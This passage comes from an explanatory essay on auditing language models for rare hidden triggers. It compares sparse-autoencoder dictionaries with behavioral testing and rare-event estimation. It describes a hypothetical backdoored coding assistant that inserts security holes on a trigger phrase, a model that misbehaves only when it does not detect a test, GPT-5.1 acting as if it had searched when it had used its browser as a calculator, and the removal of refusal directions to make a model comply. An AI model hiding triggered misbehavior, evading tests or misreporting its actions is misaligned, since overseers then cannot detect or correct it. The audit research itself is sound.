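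A follow-up experiment suggests that even a correctly labeled latent is often inactive when its concept is present. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes that the company asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting, Turner, Jermyn and Batson tested latents that Templeton and colleagues had presented as clear successes. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 text snippets, from 0 to 10, then checked whether the concept's latent was active anywhere in the highest-rated snippets. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely for them to test its latent. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive in most of the snippets where their concept was clearly present. For example, a passage about the growth of nerve fibers in the central nervous system, which Claude rated 10 for neuroscience,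 did not activate the brain science latent.

Other latents filled some of the gaps. One was active mainly near the word "brain", often where the brain science latent was inactive. But the researchers could not account for every clear instance of a concept by combining latents they could interpret. They thought that, in the worst case, the dictionary was missing much of what Sonnet had learned about important topics. The completeness count therefore overstates what an auditor would catch by watching one latent per concept. It was based on prompts that contained little more than the concept's name, about the easiest input there is.

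### Dead latents

Nearly two thirds of the latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary were dead. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found up to 90% dead when they took no precautions. They then started each latent's encoder vector pointing the same way as its dictionary direction, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With these changes, only 7% were dead in a dictionary of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. The same 7% in the 34-million-latent Sonnet dictionary would have left about 31 million latents alive. If the frequency a concept needs to get its own latent fell in proportion to the number of live latents, the dictionary would have reached concepts nearly three times rarer.

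Shi and colleagues point out that the share of dead latents measures how much of the dictionary is in use, not whether the live latents match features of the model. When a dictionary is made larger, some of the extra latents go to concepts it already had. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven, each more specific, in the largest. Other extra latents covered new concepts. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, with nothing comparable among the related latents of the smallest. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports more evidence that larger dictionaries learn narrower, combined concepts to reduce the number of active latents, rather than simply adding the concepts that smaller ones lack. The paper also used single latents from GPT-2 dictionaries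 of different sizes to predict labels in eight datasets, and found that the effect of size was complex and varied from one dataset to another.

The usual definition of "dead" can also misclassify latents for rare concepts. Both teams called a latent dead if it had not been active in 10 million tokens. A latent that responded only to a concept found on 1 token in 12 million, the threshold of the largest Sonnet dictionary, would have about a 43% chance of being called dead, however well it worked. For a concept found on one token in a billion, the chance would be 99%. Real latents are often weakly active on related text, which makes this mistake less likely. Even so, some of the latents counted as dead may be the ones an auditor most wants, and finding out would take a much larger sample of text.

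### Dark matter

Researchers use "dark matter" in two senses for what a dictionary leaves unexplained. In the same Anthropic notes, Olah used it for features too rare for any dictionary to have found. By his count, the largest Sonnet dictionary had resolved 13 million features, including some for San Francisco neighborhoods. But Claude can also answer questions about street intersections and small coffee shops there. Olah assumed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, which implies at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Claude could also answer questions about Olah himself, though the team was far from finding a "Chris Olah" latent.

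Olah thought that such features might make up the vast majority, though each would matter less because it is uncommon. That would not reassure an auditor looking for a rare trigger. He wrote that features rarer than some level may be effectively impossible to find without a dictionary learning method that is orders of magnitude more efficient. His estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. As in Templeton and colleagues' second caveat, a model might instead represent a particular shop by combining features for coffee, a street and a neighborhood, in which case far fewer features would be missing than Olah supposed.

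Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use "dark matter" to mean reconstruction error. This error is substantial even in the best dictionaries. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with those rebuilt by their 16-million-latent dictionary, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error consists of features that a larger dictionary would learn.

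They reasoned that a missing feature still adds its own direction to the activation, so a linear map, which only scales and adds the activation's numbers, should recover some of what the dictionary left out. For each of many public SAEs, trained on two Gemma 2 models and one from Meta's Llama family, they fitted a map on 150,000 activations and tested it on 97,000 others. The maps predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. Among dictionaries with similar numbers of active latents, the predictable part of the error in the middle layers shrank as the dictionary grew, while the rest stayed about the same even when the size increased more than tenfold. New SAEs trained on this remainder reconstructed their target less well than those trained on the predictable part, and their latents were harder to interpret. Both parts harmed the model's predictions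 in proportion to their size.

Much of this dark matter is therefore probably not undiscovered features, and adding latents of the same kind would not remove it. A low error also cannot replace a count of concepts, because missing a rare feature adds so little to the error.

Engels and colleagues also found that the errors of a small dictionary, multiplied by a constant, predicted the errors of larger ones token by token. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. A second, larger dictionary therefore does not give an auditor an independent check on a suspicious text. These results come from 300 passages of ordinary text, so they do not show what happens to the error on a trigger that was absent from the dictionary's training data.

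### Counts on newer dictionaries

Newer dictionaries cover more models and more layers, but they are not larger. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The widest SAEs have about a million latents and exist for only four layers of each model. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one of these sets, generally recommends dictionaries of 64,000 or 256,000 latents. The Sonnet rule may not apply to Gemma. If it did, a dictionary of 256,000 latents, all of them alive, would have a threshold near 1 token in 256,000. A trigger phrase that occurred once in a billion tokens would be about 4,000 times too rare to meet it.

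McDougall and colleagues evaluate their dictionaries by reconstruction, by how well a model can describe the latents, and by how often latents are active. They say that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and that measuring how much is missing and how much it matters is an open problem. Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. A dictionary that stays at a million latents probably captures a smaller share of a model's features as models grow.

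More recent counts come from image models, because some image datasets come with labels for every concept in every picture. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an SAE trained on image data whose best-matching feature for "purple underparts", in a dataset of bird photographs, retrieved four pictures, none of which showed a purple underside. The paper attributes this to rarity, since very few of the birds have the trait. This agrees with the Sonnet result, though it is only one example.

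The same paper gives a reason for caution about counts in general. Its score for how well latents matched the labeled concepts rose steadily with dictionary size even for untrained SAEs, probably because a larger set of latents is more likely to contain a good match by chance. Some language-model scores are open to the same objection. For instance, Gao and colleagues tested 61 classification tasks by searching all the latents for the one that best predicted each label, and reported that larger dictionaries generally did better. The Sonnet count is much less susceptible, because Templeton and colleagues examined five latents per concept regardless of dictionary size, and a person had to find the concept in the description.

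*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compared image SAEs with models that had learned a fixed set of human-named concepts. Coverage of the set rose as the dictionary grew, then leveled off with some concepts still missing. Allowing more latents to be active on each image kept improving coverage.

Dictionaries can also miss common concepts. Templeton and colleagues cite a report by Robert Aizi, who found latents for only 9 of 180 board-state features in a small model trained on Othello, although the state of a square is not rare in the game.

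### Concepts that nobody thought to name

Every count so far starts from a list that a person wrote, so it can show that a dictionary is incomplete but not that it is complete. Even a dictionary with latents for all the boroughs could lack latents for the coffee shops. The lists are also unrepresentative in ways that matter for safety, because elements and animals are discrete things with one-word names. *Position* (2025) argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, but it defines a concept by a description in natural language. A model may have features that no short description fits, and the counts leave these out.

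Even when a concept has a name, the name's frequency is only a rough guide to how often the model uses the feature. Many of Sonnet's latents for countries were active on passages that described the country without naming it. These features were active more often than the word searches suggest, so the threshold for getting a latent would be higher if measured in activation frequency. A feature that is active only on an exact phrase, like the one for the coding assistant's trigger, may therefore need its phrase to appear more often than a country's name before it gets a latent.

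The agreement across four unrelated categories still suggests that a concept's subject matter has little effect on whether it gets a latent, and that an unnamed feature of similar strength and frequency would have similar odds. Some unnamed features do get latents. Templeton and colleagues say they might not have predicted the latent for inner conflict that was active when Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. In the follow-up study, the researchers couldn't interpret the latent that responded most often to text about transit infrastructure, and they labeled it "unknown". Checking a dictionary against a list of named concepts misses latents like these, so a dictionary with a low score may still contain something useful that nobody was looking for.

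An auditor cannot apply these odds to a particular danger without knowing how often it occurs. If she suspected that a specific phrase triggered the security hole, she could repeat Templeton and colleagues' procedure in minutes by typing the phrase and reading the descriptions of the five strongest latents. She could also ask the coding assistant for a program, include the phrase in the prompt, and see whether the security hole appeared.

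## How many tests a rare behavior takes, compared with the dictionary's frequency threshold

A tester with no particular phrase in mind has to sample inputs from some population until the misbehavior appears. The expected number of tests can be calculated and compared with the frequency threshold that Templeton and colleagues measured. They found that a dictionary needs about *M* alive latents to represent a concept that appears once in *M* tokens.

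### Waiting for a failure

Suppose a model misbehaves on a share *p* of queries and the tester draws *n* queries independently. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and

$$\Pr[\text{at least one failure}] = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, e^(−*np*) has to fall to 0.05, which happens when *np* is ln 20, or about 3. The tester therefore needs about 3/*p* tests. If the trigger phrase appears in one query in 10 million, she needs about 30 million queries. With 10 million, her chance of seeing the security hole is 63%, and with one million it is under 10%.

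Solving the same equation for *p* gives the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for *p* is about 3/*n*, because any higher failure rate would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects. If none of 1,500 people on a new drug has a particular reaction, they can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 person in 500. Likewise, a thousand clean tests of the coding assistant leave open a failure rate of 1 in 333.

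The bound gives little assurance about a deployment much larger than the test. Suppose the tester starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the next *kn* queries are also clean is (*n* + 1)/((*k* + 1)*n* + 1), or roughly 1/(*k* + 1). A product that passes a million tests then has about one chance in eleven of handling ten million queries without a failure. A tester could be more optimistic given good reason, apart from these tests, to expect a very low failure rate.

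In practice 3/*p* is a minimum, because one bad output among millions is easy to overlook. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on real conversations. The new model is given the opening of a conversation that users had with an earlier model and writes the next reply, which other language models check for misbehavior. Before examining how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, the researchers calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior would have to be for them to notice it. They assumed that their audit would recognize a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds with a 5% chance of missing any of them. With about 700,000 conversations, the threshold was 0.00286%, or 1 conversation in 35,000. A behavior at that rate would be expected to appear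 20 times in the sample, so their standard requires 20/*p* tests, nearly seven times as many as 3/*p*. Catching the coding assistant's one-in-10-million phrase by this standard would take 200 million conversations.

Running more tests does not correct errors caused by a test environment that differs from the live product. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI called calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between their test environment and the live product.

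### The same limit in older software

Engineers of aircraft and other safety-critical systems faced the same problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that they began thinking about it because some systems were required to have a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In their original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they concluded that such requirements are often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art.

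In the same year, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, that no statistical method avoids the problem. They concluded that models projecting how reliability improves as engineers find and fix faults do not remove the need for excessive testing. They concluded the same about fault-tolerant software, which runs several separately written versions of a program on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

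That assumption matters for language models too. If behavioral tests miss one danger in ten and a feature dictionary misses one in ten, the two together miss one in a hundred only if their misses are independent. If both methods miss the same rare things, adding the dictionary catches almost nothing new. The difficulty Butler and Finelli described with separately written programs would then apply to separately designed audits.

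Language models are easier to test than aircraft in that a developer can run thousands of copies at once, and a test takes seconds. But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed models answer billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands, which makes models harder to test in that respect.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

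Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to get more information out of each test. An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. A model's outputs are partly random, so a query that usually gets a refusal might get a harmful answer once in ten thousand attempts. The researchers define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a sampled output shows the behavior. Testers can sometimes compute it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Otherwise they have to sample many outputs from the same query.

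A few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities account for most of the risk, so the problem is to predict the highest probability among a deployment's *n* queries from only *m* test queries. The Gumbel-tail method does this in four steps.

1. For each test query, convert the elicitation probability *p*ᵢ to a score ψᵢ = −log(−log *p*ᵢ). The score rises with the probability, and the conversion spreads out very small values.
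2. Take the ten highest scores and note what share *S* of the test queries scores at least as high as each.
3. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, through those ten points. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, supplies the reason for expecting a line. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many samples follows one of three standard forms. One of these is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this scale.
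4. Extend the line to the point where *S* equals 1/*n*, and convert the score found there back to a probability:

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

(The paper prints the first formula with a minus sign before *b*, apparently a slip, since its own preceding line gives a plus.)

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The base-10 exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, when the queries are ten times rarer. Extrapolating along the straight line shrinks it by a third again at each further tenfold step, so the highest probability has an exponent of about −2.7 among 10,000 queries and −1.8 among 100,000. No test query produced a harmful answer more than once in 10,000 attempts, yet the tester should expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to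 include one that does so about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel-tail method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects. For each subject, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, and they computed the probability that the model under test would answer each one with a specific harmful sentence. They then held out most of the queries and used samples of 100 to 1,000 to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 of the held-out ones. They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, while the Gumbel-tail method fits a line to the top ten.

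The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, and underestimates are the worse mistake for safety. But its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the baseline. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were much better than the baseline at estimating the share of queries that would exceed a given elicitation probability, with average errors of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 or more. A second set of experiments tested whether a model given various instructions would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. Both methods forecast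 the worst case there with little error.

The forecasts depend on the test queries and the deployment queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails. They point out that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model and that users may find new applications for it. Their largest extrapolation was about three orders of magnitude, from 100 queries to 90,000. A forecast from 1,000 queries to 10 million would go one order further than anything they checked.

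For the coding assistant, the more serious weakness is that the method needs near misses. A dangerous question phrased slightly better gets a harmful answer slightly more often, so the top ten test queries help predict the top one in a million. With a trigger phrase, there may be no such gradual increase. On every query without the phrase, the assistant inserts security holes only at the low rate of its ordinary mistakes. The ten highest scores would come from programs that are hard to write securely, and the fitted line would forecast more of the same mistakes. Nothing in the sample would show that the assistant behaves completely differently on one query in 10 million.

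### Making the rare event common, then correcting for it

A second approach changes the inputs so that failures are frequent, then corrects the count. Wu and Hilton developed it for language models under the name low probability estimation. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ask for the probability that an input from a precisely specified distribution leads to a given output when that probability is far too small to measure by sampling. In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution *Q* that favors failures instead of the real distribution *P*, and weights each failure by how much less likely its input is under *P*:

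$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure}]\right]$$

Suppose *Q* puts the trigger phrase in half of its queries, *P* puts it in one in 10 million, and the two otherwise agree. Half the tests then fail, each failure gets a weight of 2 in 10 million, and the estimate is 1 in 10 million after a handful of tests. But the tester has to find the phrase before constructing such a *Q*. Wu and Hilton's two importance sampling methods search for suitable inputs automatically, using gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the output.

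Activation extrapolation estimates how often a model produces a rare output without searching for an input that causes it. The tester runs ordinary inputs, records the model's last activation on each, and splits every activation into two uncorrelated parts. If the parts are also independent, any first part can be combined with any second part, so *n* real activations yield *n*² artificial ones. The tester then counts how many of these would produce the rare output.

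Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and activation extrapolation on language models with one, two and four layers. They found the true probabilities by brute force, with about 4.3 billion samples for each kind of input, and selected outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to reliably find such outputs. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by activation extrapolation and then plain sampling. The setting was artificial, since the inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens and the behavior was a single output token, which a developer could filter out.

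They remained interested in activation extrapolation because some bad inputs may be impossible to find by searching. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can work back from output to input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is hopeless, but estimating its probability is easy, because the outputs behave like random numbers. A trigger phrase could be just as hard to find, but it is less clear that the probability of the behavior it triggers would be as easy to estimate, because recombining activations from ordinary prompts would probably not reproduce whatever the phrase does inside the model. Activation extrapolation starts from activations on a sample of inputs, just as dictionary learning does.

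Later work has improved the estimates without removing these limits. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest outputs and returns an estimate of exactly zero, which an auditor could mistake for evidence that the behavior never occurs. Their method works on activations and breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a probability of 1 in a billion. At each step, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the rare output and generates variations of them. It often beat Wu and Hilton's activation method when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new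 method also relies on a fitted model of what ordinary activations look like, so errors in that model carry over to the estimate.

The chain can also run on prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated the probabilities of severe behavior with as few as 200 tests. The behaviors they tested were extremely long responses and, on the open models, endless repetition. Both come in degrees, so the method can select the prompts with the longest responses and vary them to get longer ones still. Again, this doesn't work for the coding assistant's phrase, which doesn't come in degrees. The researchers also generated their prompts from random numbers, and they say that the resulting probabilities don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

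Other methods hold the query fixed and look for rare responses to it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes one that adjusts a model's activations to make an unsafe version, samples from it, and reweights the results for the original model. This helps when a harmful query usually gets a refusal, but someone must supply the query. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to produce probable transcripts that show a given rare behavior. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline that samples the original model until it has collected real examples, then trains on those. Collecting each example takes about 1/*p* samples, which is the sampling the training methods were supposed to avoid.

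### The two costs in tokens

Tests and latents differ, but both use text, so they can be roughly compared in tokens. For the phrase that appears in one query in 10 million, testing needs 30 million queries. If each query and the program written in reply total 1,000 tokens, that is 30 billion tokens.

The number of alive latents the dictionary needs depends on how many of those 1,000 tokens activate the feature. If only one does, the feature is active on 1 token in 10 billion, and the dictionary needs about 10 billion alive latents to meet the threshold. If all of them do, the feature is active on 1 token in 10 million, and about 10 million alive latents are enough. The largest Sonnet dictionary had 12 million alive latents.

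Converting latents to training tokens takes one more assumption. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary used 2,500 training tokens per latent. At that ratio, for a dictionary covering one layer:

| Tokens per bad query on which the feature is active | Activation frequency | Alive latents needed | Training tokens | Compared with 30 billion tokens of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion | 25 trillion | about 800 times as many |
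| 10 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion | 2.5 trillion | about 80 times as many |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 250 billion | about 8 times as many |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 25 billion | slightly fewer |

The pattern does not depend on how rare the behavior is or how long the queries are. A tester needs about three bad queries to come up. When a dictionary is trained at this ratio with just enough latents to reach the feature, the feature activates on about 2,500 training tokens. The two methods need the same amount of data when each bad query activates the feature on about 830 tokens. Every tenfold reduction in that number makes the dictionary need ten times more data relative to testing.

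The ratio of 2,500 could be too high or too low. At the slower growth in text that Gao and colleagues measured, the top row would need about 2.6 trillion tokens instead of 25 trillion. BeFOND needed only about a dozen tokens per latent, though that may not be enough for rare features. The comparison also slightly favors the dictionary, because a feature at the threshold has only roughly even odds of having a latent, while the tester's figure is for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior. At even odds, the tester would need only about 7 million queries, or 7 billion tokens.

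Each training token also takes more computation in a larger dictionary, because the encoder multiplies each activation by a vector for every latent. With 10 billion latents and activations of 4,000 numbers, that is 40 trillion multiplications per token, about 40 times as many as a trillion-parameter model needs to process the token if it uses all its parameters. With 10 million latents, the encoder adds only a few percent. Testing also takes extra work, since a grader must read every output. Even so, training a dictionary large enough for a feature that is active on one token per bad query would take far more computation than the tests.

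Both columns assume that the phrase is as common in the text as in real queries. Jones and colleagues' assumption of a shared distribution applies to the dictionary as well as the test suite. If the phrase is a tenth as common in the dictionary's training text as in real queries, the dictionary needs ten times as many latents. If some website has discussed the phrase at length, the dictionary might need far fewer.

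### Differences that a count of tokens hides

A test reveals a behavior only if the behavior occurs, whereas a dictionary can learn a feature from any text that activates it. The difference is largest when a behavior requires several conditions. Suppose the coding assistant inserts the security hole only if the program handles payments, the user writes in Portuguese, and the file header names a certain year. If each condition holds in 1 query in 200 and they are independent, all three hold in 1 query in 8 million, and the tester needs 24 million queries. Each condition's feature is far more common. Even if it is active on only one of the 1,000 tokens in such a query, its frequency is 1 in 200,000, well above what a dictionary with a million alive latents needs to learn it. But the auditor would see only harmless labels, as with the latents that together identify New York City.

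One such condition could be that the model is not being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a model whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, but only about 5% of the real conversations. A model that misbehaves only when it does not detect a test would never fail the tests it recognizes, however many were run. Replaying real conversations largely avoids this problem, because the model in that study flagged the replays about as rarely as the real conversations. A dictionary's training text can include both evaluations and ordinary conversations, so the feature that distinguishes them might be one of the easier ones to learn, even if the misbehavior never occurs in the text.

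Developers can also search a dictionary many times after training it once, but this advantage is limited because they can reuse stored test outputs too. Williams and colleagues graded the same simulated conversations for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and a developer could later grade them for a twenty-first. Both the dictionary and the stored outputs describe one version of the model, so a substantially retrained model needs new tests and at least a check that the old dictionary still fits.

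Finally, someone has to recognize what a method has found. A tester can see that a program with a security hole is bad without knowing why the assistant wrote it, but a latent that responds to an odd phrase does not look bad. An auditor who spent one minute on each of 10 million latents would need more than 80 years of full-time work, so she would rely on machine-written descriptions, which are often too broad. The tester has a milder form of this problem. If her grader wrongly flags one sound program in 100,000, her 30 million tests produce 300 false alarms along with the three real failures, but she can rerun each flagged query and read the program. An auditor who finds a suspicious latent still has to find an input on which it leads to harm, and if that input is the one in 10 million, she is again searching for the phrase. Her search is narrower than the tester's, though, because she can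 run text through the model and rank it by how strongly it activates the latent, without waiting for the assistant to write a bad program.

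## Controlled experiments that change the text, the seed or the amount of data

The comparison in tokens assumed that the trigger phrase is as common in a dictionary's training text as in real queries. Auditors rarely have text like that and usually train dictionaries on a large public collection, mostly web pages, even when the model they are auditing answers chat messages. In 2024 four researchers measured the effect of this mismatch by training two SAEs on the same model with the same settings but different text.

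### Web pages against chat logs

The model was Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small open chat model. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on activations from the same middle layer, using 400 million tokens each. One was trained on the Pile, a public dataset that the researchers treat as web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of logged conversations between people and various chatbots. The researchers wrapped every Pile document in Qwen's chat format, as though a user had typed it, so both training sets included the markers that open and close a message.

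They tested the dictionaries on the refusal direction. To find it, researchers record the model's activation at the last token of each request in a harmful set and a harmless set, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful average. Other researchers had already used this direction to control refusals. Removing it from the model's activations tends to make the model comply with harmful requests. The model is therefore known to use this feature, and researchers can compute it without an SAE. Most tests of dictionaries lack such a feature.

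On general measures, each dictionary did better on its own kind of text, but neither failed on the other kind. The last column of the table below shows how much the model's prediction error increased when the researchers replaced its real activations with rebuilt ones.

| Dictionary's training text | Tested on | Active latents per token | Variation rebuilt | Added prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
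| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81% | 0.39 |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75% | 0.50 |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74% | 0.62 |
| Web | Web | 63 | 81% | 0.28 |

A difference of six or seven percentage points in the variation rebuilt would hardly alarm an auditor who had only the web-text dictionary. The difference on refusal was much larger. The researchers had each SAE rebuild the activations for 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests and subtracted the averages again. The constant vector in the decoder cancels, which leaves a weighted sum of dictionary directions:

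$$\mathbf{r}_{\text{rebuilt}} = \sum_i \left(\bar f_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\bar f_i$ is the average strength of latent *i* on each set of requests, and **d**ᵢ is its direction. The size of each weight measures how much that latent contributes. The researchers took the latents with the largest weights, refitted the weights to match the true refusal direction, and measured the remaining error. A single latent from the chat-text dictionary approximated the refusal direction as well as more than 32 latents from the web-text dictionary.

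The latents in the two dictionaries also differed in how easy they were to interpret. In the chat-text dictionary, the two that contributed most to refusal were active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third-largest contributor was active at the end of harmless requests. In the web-text dictionary, the largest contributor was active on formatting markers, often at the end of the assistant's reply, and the second-largest on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. An auditor searching the web-text dictionary for refusal latents would probably have passed over both.

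The researchers also tried to switch off refusal using single latents. From each dictionary, they took the latent whose direction was closest to the refusal direction and removed the latent's direction from the model's activations at every layer and token. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat-text latent made the model comply much more reliably than removing the web-text latent, and slightly more reliably than removing the refusal direction itself. The web-text latent seemed to represent mentions of harm in general, since it was often active on words such as "bomb". The researchers suspect that harmful text is common on the web but harmful instructions are rare there, so an SAE with about 32,000 latents gains little from using one for harmful instructions. Templeton and colleagues measured the same preference for frequent features in Sonnet, but in this experiment the model and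 the dictionary size stayed the same.

A dictionary trained only on the users' messages, about 100 million tokens, also rebuilt the refusal direction better than the web-text dictionary did, with a quarter of the text.

### Was it the text or the model?

A base model has learned to continue text but has had no training as an assistant, so refusal might be easy to find only in the chat model's activations. To check, the researchers trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, one on chat text and one on web text, and scored all four SAEs against the same refusal direction from the chat model. For this task, the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text, and its best single latent matched the direction more closely.

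The researchers had hoped to train one general dictionary per model and reuse it for any question, but concluded that this now seemed much less likely to work. They suggested either training very wide dictionaries on diverse text or finding efficient ways to adapt an existing dictionary to a new domain, such as fine-tuning it on chat data.

Their evidence comes from one very small model and one standard type of SAE. They trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, so they could not measure how much two SAEs with identical settings differ. The base-model runs are only a weak, partial replication. The key comparisons involve three SAEs, two trained on chat text and one on web text. If they differed only by chance, the web-text SAE would still come last a third of the time. The size of the difference, one latent against more than 32, is better evidence than the ranking.

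If the result holds, it counts against the idea that dictionaries reveal what tests miss. Refusal is one of the easiest behaviors to find by testing, because testers write inputs that resemble what users send, and a single request for bomb-making instructions is enough to trigger it. The web-text dictionary had no comparably clean latent for refusal after 400 million tokens. It had a blind spot that behavioral testing didn't share, because the web text it was trained on was further from the model's actual use.

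The gap was less severe than a missing trigger phrase would be. The web-text dictionary still rebuilt part of the refusal direction using dozens of latents, so its output kept much of the information, though nobody would recognize it by reading the labels. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, so they knew to add chat text. An auditor of the coding assistant has no known direction to score her dictionary against and no way to tell which kind of text contains the phrase.

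### How much changes with the seed alone

The seed sets the random numbers an SAE starts from. If two SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds differ in most of their latents, a difference between SAEs trained on different text is much weaker evidence that the text caused it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured the effect of the seed by changing nothing else. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile in the same order.

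Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two dictionaries requires deciding which latent corresponds to which. Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs every latent in one SAE with exactly one latent in the other and makes the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

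By this standard, two SAEs had only 42% of their latents in common. On Llama 3 8B, a larger open model, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. The 0.7 threshold is not especially strict, because two directions that just meet it share only about half their squared length. Still, random directions in a space as large as Pythia's would almost never come close to it.

Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the latents in each, or about 11,500, had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Across the nine, that makes more than 100,000 unmatched latents, three times as many as any single dictionary holds. An auditor who trains one dictionary therefore sees only some of the latents that could be learned from the same model and text.

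Some of the unshared latents looked meaningful. Descriptions written by a language model predicted fairly well when these latents would be active, though on average less well than descriptions of shared latents did. In an example Paulo and Belrose chose to show the contrast, a latent in one SAE responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer, often foreign words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is better seen as one useful way to divide up the activations than as a complete list of the features the model uses.

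Agreement depends heavily on the kind of SAE. SAEs trained with the loss function given earlier, which penalizes the strengths of active latents, were more consistent than the newer TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty and keep only the *k* strongest latents for each activation. Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and for those that allowed more active latents, and it increased with longer training. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that when an SAE with only 15 latents was retrained with five seeds, an average of 93% of latents matched between runs.

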